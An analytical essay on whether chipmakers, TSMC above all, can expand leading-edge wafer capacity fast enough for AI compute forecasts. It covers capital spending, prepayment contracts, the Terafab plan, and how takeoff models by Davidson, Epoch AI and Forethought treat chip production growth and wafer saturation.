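TSMC has become much bolder since then. In July 2026, it raised its budget for the year to $60–64 billion, according to *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The midpoint is 1.5 times its 2025 spending, the same growth Epoch AI had imagined in 2024 if TSMC tried to keep up with AI. TSMC also raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion, to $265 billion, though Wei said the schedule would depend on the market. By October it had nearly 20 fabs and packaging plants in development, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). It used to build four or five at a time, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*.

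As a share of revenue, though, TSMC's capital spending has hardly risen. Its 2026 revenue should be about $176 billion if the last quarter matches its forecast, so $62 billion of capital spending would be 35% of revenue. The share was about 33% in 2025 and around 40% during the industry's move to EUV machines. In October TSMC raised its sales growth forecast from just over 40% to 44% but did not change its capital spending budget.

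TSMC may not spend all of that. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* reports capital spending of $40.6 billion over the first nine months, including $13.8 billion in the third quarter. To reach the bottom of its range, TSMC would have to spend $19.4 billion in the fourth quarter, 40% more than in the third.

Analysts expect TSMC's budget to grow further in 2027. Goldman Sachs forecasts $85 billion and UBS $90 billion, against an average estimate of $75 billion, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a report with a Chinese transcript of the October call. The average estimate implies growth of about 1.2x, and UBS's forecast about 1.45x. On Aschenbrenner's path, AI investment doubles every year, so TSMC's customers would expand their budgets much faster than TSMC would under even the highest of these forecasts.

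Wei also said on that call that TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others. Thompson would probably take this as a sign that competition had begun to matter. 陳 reports in *AI晶片產能快被搶光！供應鏈進入「預付款時代」* that Samsung and Broadcom had signed a memorandum in July that envisages investing over $200 billion in memory, chip fabrication and packaging by 2030. But a memorandum is still far from a working alternative to TSMC.

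### Prepayments and long contracts

If TSMC is cautious because it would bear the loss, its customers could offer to bear it instead. A customer who paid for a fab in advance would remove most of the risk that worries Wei, and the overhang suggests that Nvidia could afford to.

Customers have prepaid for chip capacity on a small scale. In 2021 they paid TSMC about $4 billion to reserve future capacity, according to TechSpot's *TSMC has received $4 billion from clients to reserve future manufacturing capacity*. That was roughly an eighth of TSMC's capital spending that year, and TSMC's fabs still weren't full in 2023. SemiAnalysis reports that TSMC builds the capacity Apple asks for without demanding prepayment, because it knows Apple's plans and trusts Apple to buy the wafers.

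The sums are now far larger. 陳 puts Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers at $119 billion in April 2026. Micron has signed 16 "take-or-pay" agreements, under which customers must pay whether or not they take the chips. These agreements cover about $100 billion of future sales, and Micron has already collected $18 billion in cash. SK Hynix has five-year contracts with about ten customers.

Nvidia's total is less reassuring than its size suggests, because $95 billion of it falls due within the current financial year and mostly pays for chips that existing factories will make. A fab that TSMC starts in 2026 will make most of its chips from 2029 onwards, so a promise to buy chips in 2026 doesn't secure demand for its output. Micron's and SK Hynix's agreements are closer to what Thompson argues is needed, because they last for years and make the buyer bear the cost of weak demand.

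A long contract protects a supplier only if the customer honours it. If AI demand collapsed, many customers would want to renegotiate at once, and some might be unable to pay. The experts 陳 cites expect contracts to replace the risk of unsold stock and falling prices with the risk of broken agreements and idle factories. They also warn that customers afraid of shortages may order the same capacity from several suppliers, which makes demand look larger than it is. TSMC now sends its own teams to check that its customers' US data centres are being built and have power.

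TSMC also seems to worry about whether customers can pay. In November 2026, *TSMC Says AI Chip Orders Haven't Budged* (Faisal, 2026) described reports that TSMC had begun setting a credit limit for each customer, demanding cash for orders above the limit and asking some customers to prepay to hold their capacity. TSMC has not confirmed the reports. Such rules would protect it from customers who default on orders, but wouldn't by themselves finance a new fab. Sims, in *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes*, reports that in 2027 TSMC may charge an extra 10–15% for orders beyond what customers had originally projected, which would give them a more direct incentive to ask for enough capacity early.

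Prepayment therefore answers Thompson's objection in principle, and AI customers have already accepted such terms from memory makers. But nobody has yet announced a deal for leading-edge logic in which customers guarantee several years of a new fab's output. Without many such deals, capacity is unlikely to grow as fast as Aschenbrenner's forecast requires.

### Terafab

Elon Musk has proposed a different solution, in which a customer builds the fabs. SpaceX and Tesla plan a chip complex in Texas called Terafab, which would start at 100,000 wafers a month and later reach a million. They eventually aim to make enough chips each year to draw a terawatt (1,000 GW) of power. By comparison, the AI Futures Project's revised forecast for all the world's AI data centres in 2030 is 300 GW.

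A million wafers a month is 12 million a year, as many as all the world's AI chips would need in 2030 on Aschenbrenner's path. It is almost four times the 260,000 a month that TSMC was about to reach on its two newest processes in 2026, according to Money.bg's *TSMC разширява агресивно производството на най-модерните си чипове*.

Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimated that a terawatt a year would take up to 358 fabs and $5 trillion. Tom's Hardware criticises the estimate for assuming logic fabs that are too large (50,000 wafers a month instead of about 20,000) and memory fabs that are too small (50,000 instead of 100,000–200,000), but its own estimate is still more than $4 trillion. That figure is probably a little high, because it adds an allowance for faulty chips to a wafer count that already included one. Correcting this would still leave a total of well over $3 trillion. Bernstein's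 wafer count implies that a terawatt a year needs about 3.4 million wafers a month, including memory, so Musk's million wafers a month would be far too few.

The money committed so far is tiny by comparison. The first phase involves $16.8 billion of planned investment, according to *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk’s Terafab* (Zhang, 2026), and SpaceX and Tesla still have to negotiate specific projects and spending. At $30 billion for capacity of 20,000 wafers a month, $16.8 billion would pay for about 11,000 wafers a month, or roughly 1% of the eventual target. Musk hopes to begin volume production in the second half of 2028 but concedes that the date is very uncertain. Wei replied, as quoted by SemiWiki, that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production, with "no shortcuts".

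TSMC is nevertheless discussing whether it could use some of Terafab's capacity. A deal might let Musk's companies carry much of the construction risk while TSMC supplied the expertise, which would be close to the arrangement Thompson argues for. So far the two sides disagree about control. Wei insists TSMC must run any fab it takes part in, while Musk wants Terafab to run its own fab and would let TSMC sublease only part of the site, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk*.

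## Chip production in models of AI takeoff

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on chipmakers building more factories as spending rises, but he never says how much extra output an extra dollar would buy. Anyone who models an AI takeoff mathematically has to specify this, because the models calculate each year's computing power from spending in earlier years.

Models of AI takeoff differ widely in how they represent chip production. Tom Davidson, who built the best-known takeoff model while working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, entered a growth rate for chips directly. Epoch AI's economists set no limit on how fast spending could rise but made rapid expansion very expensive. Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, have asked how fast factories could multiply if AI and robots did all the work.

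### Davidson's growth rate for chips

In his *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson (2023) estimated how long it would take to go from AI that can do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks (weighted by what people earn for them) to AI that can do all of them. He calculated the computing power of the largest training run by multiplying spending on chips, performance per dollar, and the efficiency of the algorithms.

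Factory output enters Davidson's model through the first quantity, world spending on chips. Davidson expects governments and companies to "wake up" at some point to the possibility that AI will add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the economy. After that, he thinks, buyers will pay almost anything for chips, and production will limit how many they can get. He therefore treats world spending on chips as a count of chips, and performance per dollar as performance per chip. He acknowledges that this ignores the higher prices desperate buyers would pay.

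Davidson's central estimate is that the number of chips then grows at 22% a year. His rates compound continuously, so 22% means a yearly factor of e^0.22, or 1.25x. He would be surprised by growth below 10% (1.11x) or above 40% (1.49x). The table gives the evidence he considered, with his rates converted to yearly factors.

| Evidence | Davidson's rate | Growth factor per year | His reservation |
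|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the whole chip industry | 6–18% | 1.06–1.20x | Demand was far weaker than it would be after "wake up" |
| TSMC's revenue | 14–29% | 1.15–1.34x | TSMC could take skilled staff from rivals |
| Munitions in the Second World War | 20–45% | 1.22–1.57x | Chips have a much more complicated supply chain |
| Fabs double in the time it takes to build one (2–5 years) | 14–35% | 1.15–1.42x | Probably too fast |
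| Sales of AI chips | about 30% | 1.35x | AI chips were displacing other chips |

Davidson got 22% by using his judgement to narrow the ranges for TSMC, munitions and fabs, then averaging their midpoints. He calls the numbers in this part of the report "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data", which seems fair. For example, TSMC's revenue grew considerably faster than its wafer capacity. Davidson recognised this risk and cited TSMC's capital spending, which was growing 35% a year, as a sign that the growth was real, but spending has also outpaced capacity.

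The fab estimate is also shaky. It would be right if every existing fab could spare enough experts to set up exactly one new fab at a time. A chipmaker with the money and staff can start several at once, so the number of fabs could double in less time than it takes to build one. If experts are scarce, doubling takes longer.

Davidson gave no weight to the growth in AI chip sales because it probably came from displacing other chips. That makes sense for the long run, but it gave him a rate much closer to the growth of factories than to the growth of accelerator production, which Dean later put at 1.65x a year.

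Davidson loosely assumed, based on spending on discrete graphics chips, that the world's chip supply would grow fivefold between 2022 and 2030. That is 1.22x a year, only slightly slower than the 1.25x a year after "waking up".

### Where the speed comes from

This model doesn't represent fabs separately. It distinguishes the chips made each year from the installed stock, which slows takeoff slightly, but it uses each year's spending to represent the chips made that year. Fab construction time matters only because Davidson used it as evidence for the 22% growth rate. Growth continues until spending on chips reaches 10% of world output, or about $10 trillion. Starting from the $20 billion he estimated for the AI chip market, that would take 28 years at 22%, and he notes that AGI usually arrives in the model before the ceiling matters.

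With chip production growing this slowly, a fast takeoff has to come from something else, such as the largest training run using a bigger share of the world's computing power. That share was tiny in 2022, and Davidson expected there to be room for it to grow 10-fold to 1,000-fold when takeoff began. His central guess is that it would grow 75% a year. Adding the 22% for chips gives 97%, which, compounded continuously, means the hardware for the largest run grows 2.6x a year until one project's share can grow no further. He imagines a company or government buying most of TSMC's or Nvidia's output for a year and making the largest training run 100 times bigger.

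Growth in chip production accounts for very little of the increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) during takeoff. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson's summary of his conclusions, gives a 50% chance that takeoff lasts less than three years. His best guess is that effective compute has to rise 10,000-fold between the 20% and 100% milestones. If chip output grows 1.25x a year, it doesn't quite double in three years. The rest of the increase has to come from concentrating chips in one training run, better chips and better algorithms.

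Davidson also lists the difficulty of expanding chip production, "due to the immense complexity of the supply chain", as a reason takeoff might last more than five years. People who doubt that fabs can grow quickly therefore have little reason to disagree with him. Halving his 22% growth rate would leave chip output after three years at 1.4 times its starting level instead of 1.9 times, which would change a 10,000-fold increase by about a third.

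### Better chips through research

Davidson's boldest assumption about hardware concerns chip design. He compared the growth of performance per dollar with the growth of the semiconductor industry's cumulative research spending, adjusted for inflation. From 2006 to 2022, cumulative spending grew 5.4% a year and the performance per dollar of GPUs grew 28% a year, so each doubling of cumulative spending came with 5.2 doublings of performance per dollar (28 divided by 5.4).

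After "wake up", he expects yearly research spending to grow at 17%, up from about 5%. As evidence, he notes that US defence research grew 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and that research spending at ASML and Nvidia grew 17% and 19% a year from 2016 to 2021. If cumulative spending also grew at 17%, performance per dollar would grow at 5.2 × 17%, or 88% compounded continuously, which is 2.4x a year.

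Growth would reach that rate slowly, because a few years of higher spending add little to decades of past research. Suppose the industry has spent 20 times its current yearly budget in total, so the total is growing 5% a year. If the yearly budget then starts growing at 17%, performance per dollar grows 1.3x a year at first, 1.5x after five years and 1.8x after ten. These figures keep the 5.2 constant, whereas Davidson lowers it as chips approach physical limits. He worries that the model may underestimate how quickly growth speeds up, since buyers might raise research spending in one jump.

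Multiplying these rates by the 1.25x growth in the number of chips gives the growth of total computing output. It starts at about 1.6x a year, reaches 1.9x after five years and would eventually approach 3x. The starting rate is well below the 2.3x that Dean expected from factories and chip designers before any takeoff.

The eventual 2.4x growth in performance per dollar has much less support than the 1.25x growth in chips. Even in the late 1990s, chipmakers increased transistors per square centimetre by only about 1.6x a year. The figure of 5.2 is also uncertain, since Davidson's data give 7.1 for 1970 to 2008 and 4.3 for 2008 to 2018, which would make long-run growth 3.3x or 2.1x.

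Keeping research and factories apart creates another problem, because a better chip often needs a finer manufacturing process. This is largely why each wafer of capacity now costs TSMC so much more to build. In Davidson's model, faster research improves every new chip without adding any burden to the factories.

### GATE and the price of hurrying

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI automation and the world economy, has no fixed growth rate for chips. To make people's consumption as valuable as possible over the long run, an imaginary planner divides each year's world output among consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware and research. More computing power lets AI do more tasks, which raises output and gives the planner more to invest.

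With nothing to slow it down, the planner could put trillions of dollars into chips immediately and receive trillions of dollars' worth. Epoch AI prevents this with an adjustment cost, a standard device in economics that makes each unit of new capital dearer when an economy adds a lot of it at once. If x is the computing power added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, the cost formula in *GATE* can be rearranged as:

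**cost ÷ ordinary price = ((1 + a·x)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ·a·x)**

The timescale a is 2 years by default, and the exponent χ is 4. The new stock is the old stock, minus 30% for chips that fail or become obsolete, plus the new computing power.

Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power, and a unit ordinarily costs $1 billion. The table applies the formula in yearly steps.

| Units added in the year | Stock at the end of the year | Cost at the ordinary price | Cost with the adjustment |
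|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 (no growth) | $30 billion | $69 billion |
| 50 | 120 (1.2x) | $50 billion | $188 billion |
| 100 | 170 (1.7x) | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
| 155 | 225 (2.25x) | $155 billion | $3.5 trillion |

Adding 100 units costs ten times the ordinary price on average, and the last unit costs 27 times that price. Growth of 2.25x, the rate in *AI 2027*, costs about 23 times the ordinary price. Even replacing worn-out chips costs more than twice the ordinary price. This seems wrong, because an industry that only replaces its old products isn't straining its suppliers.

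At high rates of growth, the planner must spend about ten times as much to get 1.8 times the chips. Epoch AI's 2024 projection uses a much more optimistic rule, under which spending ten times as much yields about 3.4 times the output. The two rules aren't exactly comparable, because one penalises growth relative to the existing stock and the other relates spending to production, but they give very different estimates of what a trillion dollars could buy.

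### How Epoch AI chose the numbers

The two-year timescale comes from fab construction. *GATE* cites a study by VerWey of 635 fab projects between 1990 and 2020, in which the time from the start of construction to production was 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region. Epoch AI allows a range of 1 to 4 years.

The exponent has a weaker basis. For ordinary capital, such as buildings and machinery, Epoch AI uses adjustment costs that rise with the square of investment, a relationship economists have estimated from company and national data. It argues that chip production should be harder to scale because it depends on specialised lithography, packaging and chemicals, so it sets the exponent at 4, with a range of 3 to 5. It did not base that choice on data about chip prices or past expansions. With an exponent of 3, adding 100 units in the example would cost $433 billion, less than half the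 cost with an exponent of 4.

The paper's explanation of the timescale also overstates the penalty in an example. The example assumes that a year's spending equals the value of the existing stock, with a timescale of one year and an exponent of 2. The paper reports that about 70% of the money is lost to adjustment costs, but under the formula about 27% is lost and 73% turns into computing power. With the default values, only 37% of the money would turn into computing power, barely enough to replace the chips that wear out.

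### The growth that GATE implies

By default, *GATE* begins in 2025 with $200 billion of spending on computing hardware, a price based on the H100, and enough computing power for 10²⁸ operations a year to run AI systems. If this computing power is nearly the whole stock, it is worth about $10 billion at the H100's price. The $200 billion then adds 1.28 times the existing stock in the first year, while 30% of the old stock is lost, so computing power grows to roughly 2.0 times its starting level.

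Performance per dollar initially grows about 1.3x a year in the model. If the stock kept growing 2.0x a year, the number of chips produced, counted at constant cost, would therefore grow about 1.5x a year, faster than Davidson's 1.25x and slower than Dean's 1.65x.

The result depends heavily on the starting stock, which Epoch AI allows to be ten times smaller or larger than the default. A stock of 10²⁷ operations a year gives first-year growth of 3.4x, and 10²⁹ gives 1.2x. The default also implies that buyers spent $200 billion on hardware worth $13 billion at ordinary prices, but nobody in 2025 was paying 16 times the ordinary price of an H100. Even with the larger stock, buyers would have paid about four times the ordinary price, so the penalty seems too harsh for the growth rates the industry had already reached.

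After the first year, growth depends on how much the planner decides to spend. If the planner immediately put a tenth of world output, $11 trillion, into hardware, it would spend 55 times the default amount but get only 3.4 times as much computing power. The stock would still grow fivefold that year. A real buyer could not get that many chips within a year at any price, because the fabs to make them wouldn't exist.

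The main weakness of using a cost to represent a delay is that the model can overestimate chip supply in the first years of a sudden boom. A fab takes about two years to build, but Epoch AI converted that time into an added cost, so the planner can pay more and receive the chips immediately.

GATE's penalty for fast growth may be too strict in later years. It depends only on a year's additions relative to the current stock, so growth of 1.7x a year costs ten times the normal price in the tenth year as well as the first, even though suppliers have spent a decade expanding. A chipmaker that orders machines early and builds steadily can open many fabs each year without paying ten times the normal price for them.

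The planner in *GATE* can't quickly overcome this problem through research. *GATE* uses Davidson's estimate of the returns to hardware research but assumes that money is a poor substitute for researchers. A tenfold increase in research spending raises growth in performance per dollar from 27.5% to about 38% a year, well below the 88% that Davidson's model reaches in the long run.

### Factories that build factories

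Davidson's 22% figure is for an expansion carried out by people. He thought anything above 40% would be surprising, partly because of the "staggering complexity" of chip production and partly because it needs workers with specialised skills. If AI could do the work of engineers, and robots the work of technicians and builders, the need for skilled workers would disappear and the complexity would matter less.

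In *The Industrial Explosion*, a Forethought paper they call "a rough research note", Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI would set off rapid growth in physical industry. This growth would begin after AI had sharply accelerated its own development, and would proceed more slowly than that acceleration.

In what Forethought calls the chip-production feedback loop, AI systems and robots build fabs, the fabs make chips, and the chips run more AI systems, which can direct the construction of more fabs. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for this kind of self-reinforcing growth is stronger in physical industry than in software. One reason to agree is that a second factory can produce as much as the first, whereas each new software improvement usually takes more research than the last.

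In the first of the three stages that Davidson and Hadshar describe, robots are still scarce and AI directs human workers, telling them what to do and how to do it. They estimate that this could raise physical output about 10-fold within a few years. Their breakdown has individual workers becoming twice as productive, better-run organisations tripling output, and twice as many people doing manual work. (The product is 12, which they round down.)

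A 10-fold increase in "a few years" is 2.2x a year if that means three years, or 1.6x a year if it means five. Those rates can't be applied to chips, because a leading-edge fab's machines determine how many wafers it can process. The fab already runs day and night with few people on the factory floor, so doubling its workforce would add very little. Better management could raise the share of dies that work, but that share is already between 50% and 85%, so even a perfect yield would raise output only 1.2-fold to 2-fold. The rest of a 10-fold increase would have to come from new fabs and the machines to fill them.

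In the second stage, robots replace human manual workers too. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, with current physical technology and AI doing all the thinking, robots and their factories could reproduce themselves about once a year. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines assemble products atom by atom. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for an industrial economy that eventually doubles every week.

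*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) reaches the same one-year doubling time using official input–output tables, which record what every US industry buys from every other industry. According to Forethought's interview with Damon Binder, *How fast is post AGI growth*, the method estimates how fast an economy that reproduces itself could grow if labour were free.

Suppose an industry's machines and buildings are worth $100 and can produce $70 of new machines and buildings a year, after accounting for materials and repairs. In today's economy, people consume much of what is made, and employers have to find workers for every new machine. But if robots cost nothing to employ and the industry reinvests everything, its capital grows at 70% a year and doubles in about a year. Binder's tables let him do the same calculation for the whole economy, including steel, electricity and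 transport.

### AI 2027 after 2027

*AI 2027* describes a similar scenario with dates. After AI systems become superintelligent, governments set up special economic zones where the AIs can build robots and factories without the usual regulations. *AI 2027* notes that the US makes about a million cars a month, and that converting a tenth of its car factories might allow it to make 100,000 robots a month. In the scenario, robot production is heading for a million a month by mid-2028.

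These are robots, and the scenario doesn't convert them into an equivalent number of wafers. There is no good way to do so. A car factory has the large halls, power, and workers used to assembling machines from parts that a robot maker needs, whereas a fab needs ultra-clean rooms and machines that only a few companies can make. Davidson himself argued in his 2023 report that refitting existing factories, which helped wartime production so much, wouldn't be possible for cutting-edge chips. Robots from a converted car plant could help build fabs, but converting the plant wouldn't directly produce any chips.

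### Do old records still apply?

The argument that AI removes historical limits is strongest where the limit was skilled labor. Chipmakers have to train technicians for years, move experts between sites, and coordinate thousands of suppliers. TSMC's workforce grew only 8% a year from 2009 to 2020, and Davidson doubted that the company could sustain 30% growth in output for long without hiring faster. An AI that could be copied a million times would remove that constraint. Past growth rates also reflect demand, which might be far higher in an economy run by AI.

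But the records also reflect steps that more people or AIs could not speed up. Concrete has to cure. Gases deposit and etch thin layers at speeds that depend on chemistry, and each wafer goes through hundreds of such steps in order. Engineers developing a new process have to wait for test wafers before they know whether a change worked. Better engineers would need fewer tests, but they would still have to wait for each one.

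When factories have to build their own successors, a delay before each new factory starts producing can greatly slow growth. For example, if robot factories would double every year with no delay, a two-year delay would raise the doubling time to two years and cut growth from 2x to 1.4x a year. (The growth rate g satisfies g = r·e^(−gT), where T is the delay and r is the new capacity that factories start building each year as a fraction of existing capacity.) Making the factories ten times as productive would then raise growth to only about 2.7x a year, compared with about 1,000x without the delay.

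A doubling time of one year is therefore possible with a two-year delay, but factories have to be about four times as productive as they would need to be without the delay. This requirement depends heavily on how much of the delay the estimates already include. The delay will also vary between industries. A fab can't open in months, though a workshop that makes simple robots might.

Fabs have an advantage over a factory that reproduces itself because most of their inputs come from elsewhere. The logic fabs on Aschenbrenner's path to 2030 would cost about $1.5 trillion at recent prices, or 1.4% of a year's world output. An automated economy could start building all of them in the same year, so a small industry like chipmaking could grow much faster than the whole economy for a while. The two-year delay would postpone the wafers but not reduce their number.

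Chip production can only grow rapidly during an AI takeoff if the rest of the economy can make everything a fab needs. Supplies of steel, concrete and electricity could plausibly grow fast enough, because many companies provide them and robots could expand production widely. Production of ASML's lithography machines would be much harder to expand, since their parts come from very few suppliers. Each of those suppliers would have to expand before the fabs could, and some would need new machines of their own first, so delays would add up along the supply chain.

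A one-year doubling time for the economy doesn't imply that chip production also doubles every year, because it is an average over industries in which buildings, metals and ordinary machinery count for far more than lithography. Chip production might grow faster than the average, because it is a small industry that can draw on a large economy, or slower, because a few of its inputs are so specialised.

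The people who expect an industrial explosion have several answers. Davidson and Hadshar base their one-year estimate on current physical technology, so AI inventions that sped up the slow steps would shorten it further. Binder argues that his result of roughly annual doubling holds even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation, and that scarce raw materials aren't a hard barrier. He also thinks a fast-growing economy would prefer cheap, disposable infrastructure, because if factories double every year, a building that goes up in a month and lasts five years is much better than one that lasts fifty.

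That last point is a good reply about warehouses and roads, and it might shorten the construction of a fab's outer shell. It helps less with the clean rooms and machines inside, where lower quality means fewer working chips. AI might get round this by inventing a simpler way to make chips, but nobody knows what that would be or how long it would take to develop. Today's process certainly couldn't produce the weekly doublings that Davidson and MacAskill discuss, because an industry that doubled weekly would grow about 1,000-fold in the ten weeks between a logic wafer leaving the fab and the finished accelerator shipping.

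Forecasts of the next few years depend more on the order of events than on the exact doubling time. All these accounts begin once AI can do most of the cognitive work of chipmaking. If that happened in 2030, and a new fab still took two years, the first fabs that AI planned from the start would begin producing in 2032. Until then, almost all accelerators would come from fabs that people had planned, financed and equipped, so an industrial explosion can't justify a forecast of unusually fast chip production in the years leading up to AGI.

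## Limits once AI chips have taken the available wafers

AI chips' use of leading-edge wafers can grow faster than fab capacity only while AI chips take a larger share of those wafers each year. Once that share stops rising, their wafer use can grow no faster than fab capacity.

### How long the share can keep rising

Suppose the number of wafers used for AI chips is multiplied by g_AI every year, and the total number of leading-edge wafers by g_W. AI's share is then multiplied by g_AI / g_W every year. If it starts at s₀ and can't go above s_max, the number of years until it reaches the ceiling is

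**t = ln(s_max / s₀) / ln(g_AI / g_W)**

Epoch AI estimates that accelerators from the four largest designers took about 12% of advanced logic production in 2025. If AI chips can take at most 80%, their share can grow 6.67x before it reaches that limit. If AI's wafer use grows 1.65x a year, as Dean assumed, and capacity grows 1.15x, the share grows 1.43x a year and reaches the limit after t = ln(6.67) / ln(1.43), or about 5.3 years. If AI's wafer use doubles every year instead, the share reaches the limit after about 3.4 years.

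The 12% figure is for wafers that fabs made between roughly September 2024 and August 2025, so the count starts in early 2025. AI chips would reach the ceiling in mid-2030 in the first case and in the second half of 2028 in the second case.

| Growth in AI wafer use | Growth in capacity | Years from 12% to 80% | Years from 24% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65x | 1.15x | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| 1.65x | 1.25x | 6.8 | 4.3 |
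| 2x | 1.15x | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 2x | 1.25x | 4.0 | 2.6 |

The 80% ceiling is a guess, but the answer doesn't depend much on it. With capacity growing 1.15x, AI chips would reach a 60% ceiling only six to ten months sooner. The starting share and the two growth rates affect the answer more.

Other products start losing wafers well before AI chips reach the ceiling. If AI's wafer use grows 1.65x a year and capacity grows 1.15x, AI's growth takes all of the new capacity once its share reaches 23% (0.15 / 0.65). If AI's use doubles each year, this happens at 15%. Above that share, AI's use can keep growing at the same rate only if phone and PC makers get fewer wafers than the year before. By the time AI reached 80% in the slower case, other products would have less than half the wafers they had in 2025.

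Once AI chips have taken the available wafers, growth in their wafer use would slow from 1.65x a year to 1.15x, but the chips would still improve. If performance per unit of area kept rising 1.35x a year, computing output would grow about 1.55x a year instead of 2.2x, and would take 19 months to double instead of 10.

### Why published shares range from 12% to 86%

SemiAnalysis's *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, March 2026) estimated much higher shares, with AI-related chips taking just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

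These numbers don't contradict Epoch AI's 12%, because that figure is a share of all 3–5 nm logic wafers in the world. The total is about 3.2–3.5 million, so 12% is roughly 400,000 wafers. The 400,000 excludes ordinary processors, networking chips and, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* explains, accelerators from smaller designers such as Meta and Microsoft.

Chiam and colleagues include those processors and networking chips, and divide by the output of the 3 nm process family alone. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3 are all moving to 3 nm at about the same time, so AI's share of 3 nm is far above its share of the whole leading edge. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026) gives the 86% as the share going to accelerators, which overstates SemiAnalysis's claim.

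A third measure is AI's share of EUV passes, where a pass is one exposure of a whole wafer in an EUV machine. According to EnergyNow (2026), Enverus estimates that AI used 20–25% of all passes in 2025 and will use about 30% by 2030. The measure includes memory as well as logic, because memory makers also use EUV.

| Source | Chips counted | Compared with | Year | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Four designers' accelerators | All 3–5 nm logic | 2025 | about 12% |
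| EnergyNow | AI as a whole | All EUV passes | 2025 | 20–25% |
| Chiam and colleagues | Accelerators, host processors, networking | TSMC's 3 nm | 2026 | just under 60% |
| Chiam and colleagues | Accelerators, host processors, networking | TSMC's 3 nm | 2027 | 86% |

TSMC's revenue can be used to convert roughly between the first and third rows. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC earned 33% of its wafer revenue from 3 nm, 28% from 5 nm and 8% from 2 nm, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026). So 3 nm provides a little under half of leading-edge revenue, and 60% of that is about 29%. The share of wafers is probably slightly lower, because a 3 nm wafer costs more than a 5 nm one. But Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which still outsell Rubin in 2026, use a 5 nm-class process and must be added. AI-related chips therefore probably take around a third of all leading-edge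 wafers in 2026.

That is a large rise from 12%. The midpoints of the two periods are about 16 months apart. Over that time, the share would reach 19% if AI's wafer use grew 1.65x a year, or 25% if it doubled each year. Part of the remaining gap must come from the processors and networking chips that Epoch AI leaves out. The rest could be faster growth or a disagreement between the two sets of estimates, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

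The 86% share for 2027 is a poor input to the saturation formula because it is already above the assumed ceiling. The share rises partly because phone makers are moving to 2 nm, which frees 3 nm wafers without reducing the number of wafers phones use. A better starting point is AI-related chips' share of all leading-edge wafers in mid-2026, which is a third. From there, AI-related chips would reach 80% near the end of 2028 if their wafer use grew 1.65x a year, or in early 2028 if it doubled each year.

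Both Epoch AI's 2024 projection and Dean's forecast started from AI shares of about 3–4%. If wafer capacity grows 1.15x a year, doubling the starting share means AI chips reach the ceiling 1.9 years sooner when their production grows 1.65x a year, and 1.3 years sooner when it grows 2x. At Epoch AI's middle growth rates (1.6x a year for chips and 12% a year for wafers), AI chips reach the 80% ceiling in 2033 if their 2024 share was 3%, but in late 2030 if it was 7.1%, Epoch AI's later estimate. For a forecast that stopped in 2027, starting from too low a share did not matter to the limit set by total wafers.

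Neither forecast accounted for many designers choosing the same process. A chip designed for 3 nm can't use spare 5 nm capacity without a redesign, so a shortage can appear while phones and PCs still use most leading-edge wafers. This seems to have happened in 2026. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC's 3 nm lines to run above 100% of their nominal capacity in the second half of the year, with TSMC moving some steps to other fabs to increase output.

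Moving wafers from phones to AI chips could ease the shortage somewhat. SemiAnalysis expected phones to use 437,000 3 nm wafers in 2026, and calculated that using a quarter of them for AI instead would yield about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs, provided there was enough memory and packaging.

### Clean rooms and construction time

TSMC can't relieve the shortage quickly by ordering more machines, because it has nowhere to put them. Chiam and colleagues identified clean-room space, the dust-free halls where fabs process wafers, as the limit on 3 nm production. They expected TSMC to fall short of demand for two years.

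Wei estimates that a new fab takes three to five years to reach full production, whereas Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months. A company that ordered both in 2026 could wait several years for chips after its data centre was finished.

According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, lithography and other equipment takes about 12–18 months to arrive, so a major upgrade of an existing fab takes about two years. A new leading-edge fab takes four to five years, including permits and other preparation.

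The fabs that will determine supply in 2028 are therefore already under construction. TSMC plans to start mass production at a new 3 nm fab in Tainan in the first half of 2027 and at another a year later, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). TweakTown's *TSMC can't keep up with AI chip demand* reports that a 3 nm plant in Kumamoto, Japan, is also due by 2028. If ramping up takes the one to two years that Wei gives, the later two fabs won't reach full output until 2029 or 2030.

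Converting existing lines is faster than building new fabs. TSMC is converting some 5 nm lines to 3 nm, reusing the building and much of the equipment. This eases the 3 nm shortage but doesn't increase the total supply of leading-edge wafers. Converting much older lines does increase it, and an analyst quoted in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* (Lapedus, 2026) reports that TSMC is also converting some 28 nm capacity to 3 nm.

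Epoch AI argues that long lead times also slow investment. If investors wait to see what one round of expansion earns before funding the next, longer construction means fewer rounds in a given period. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the wait, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035.

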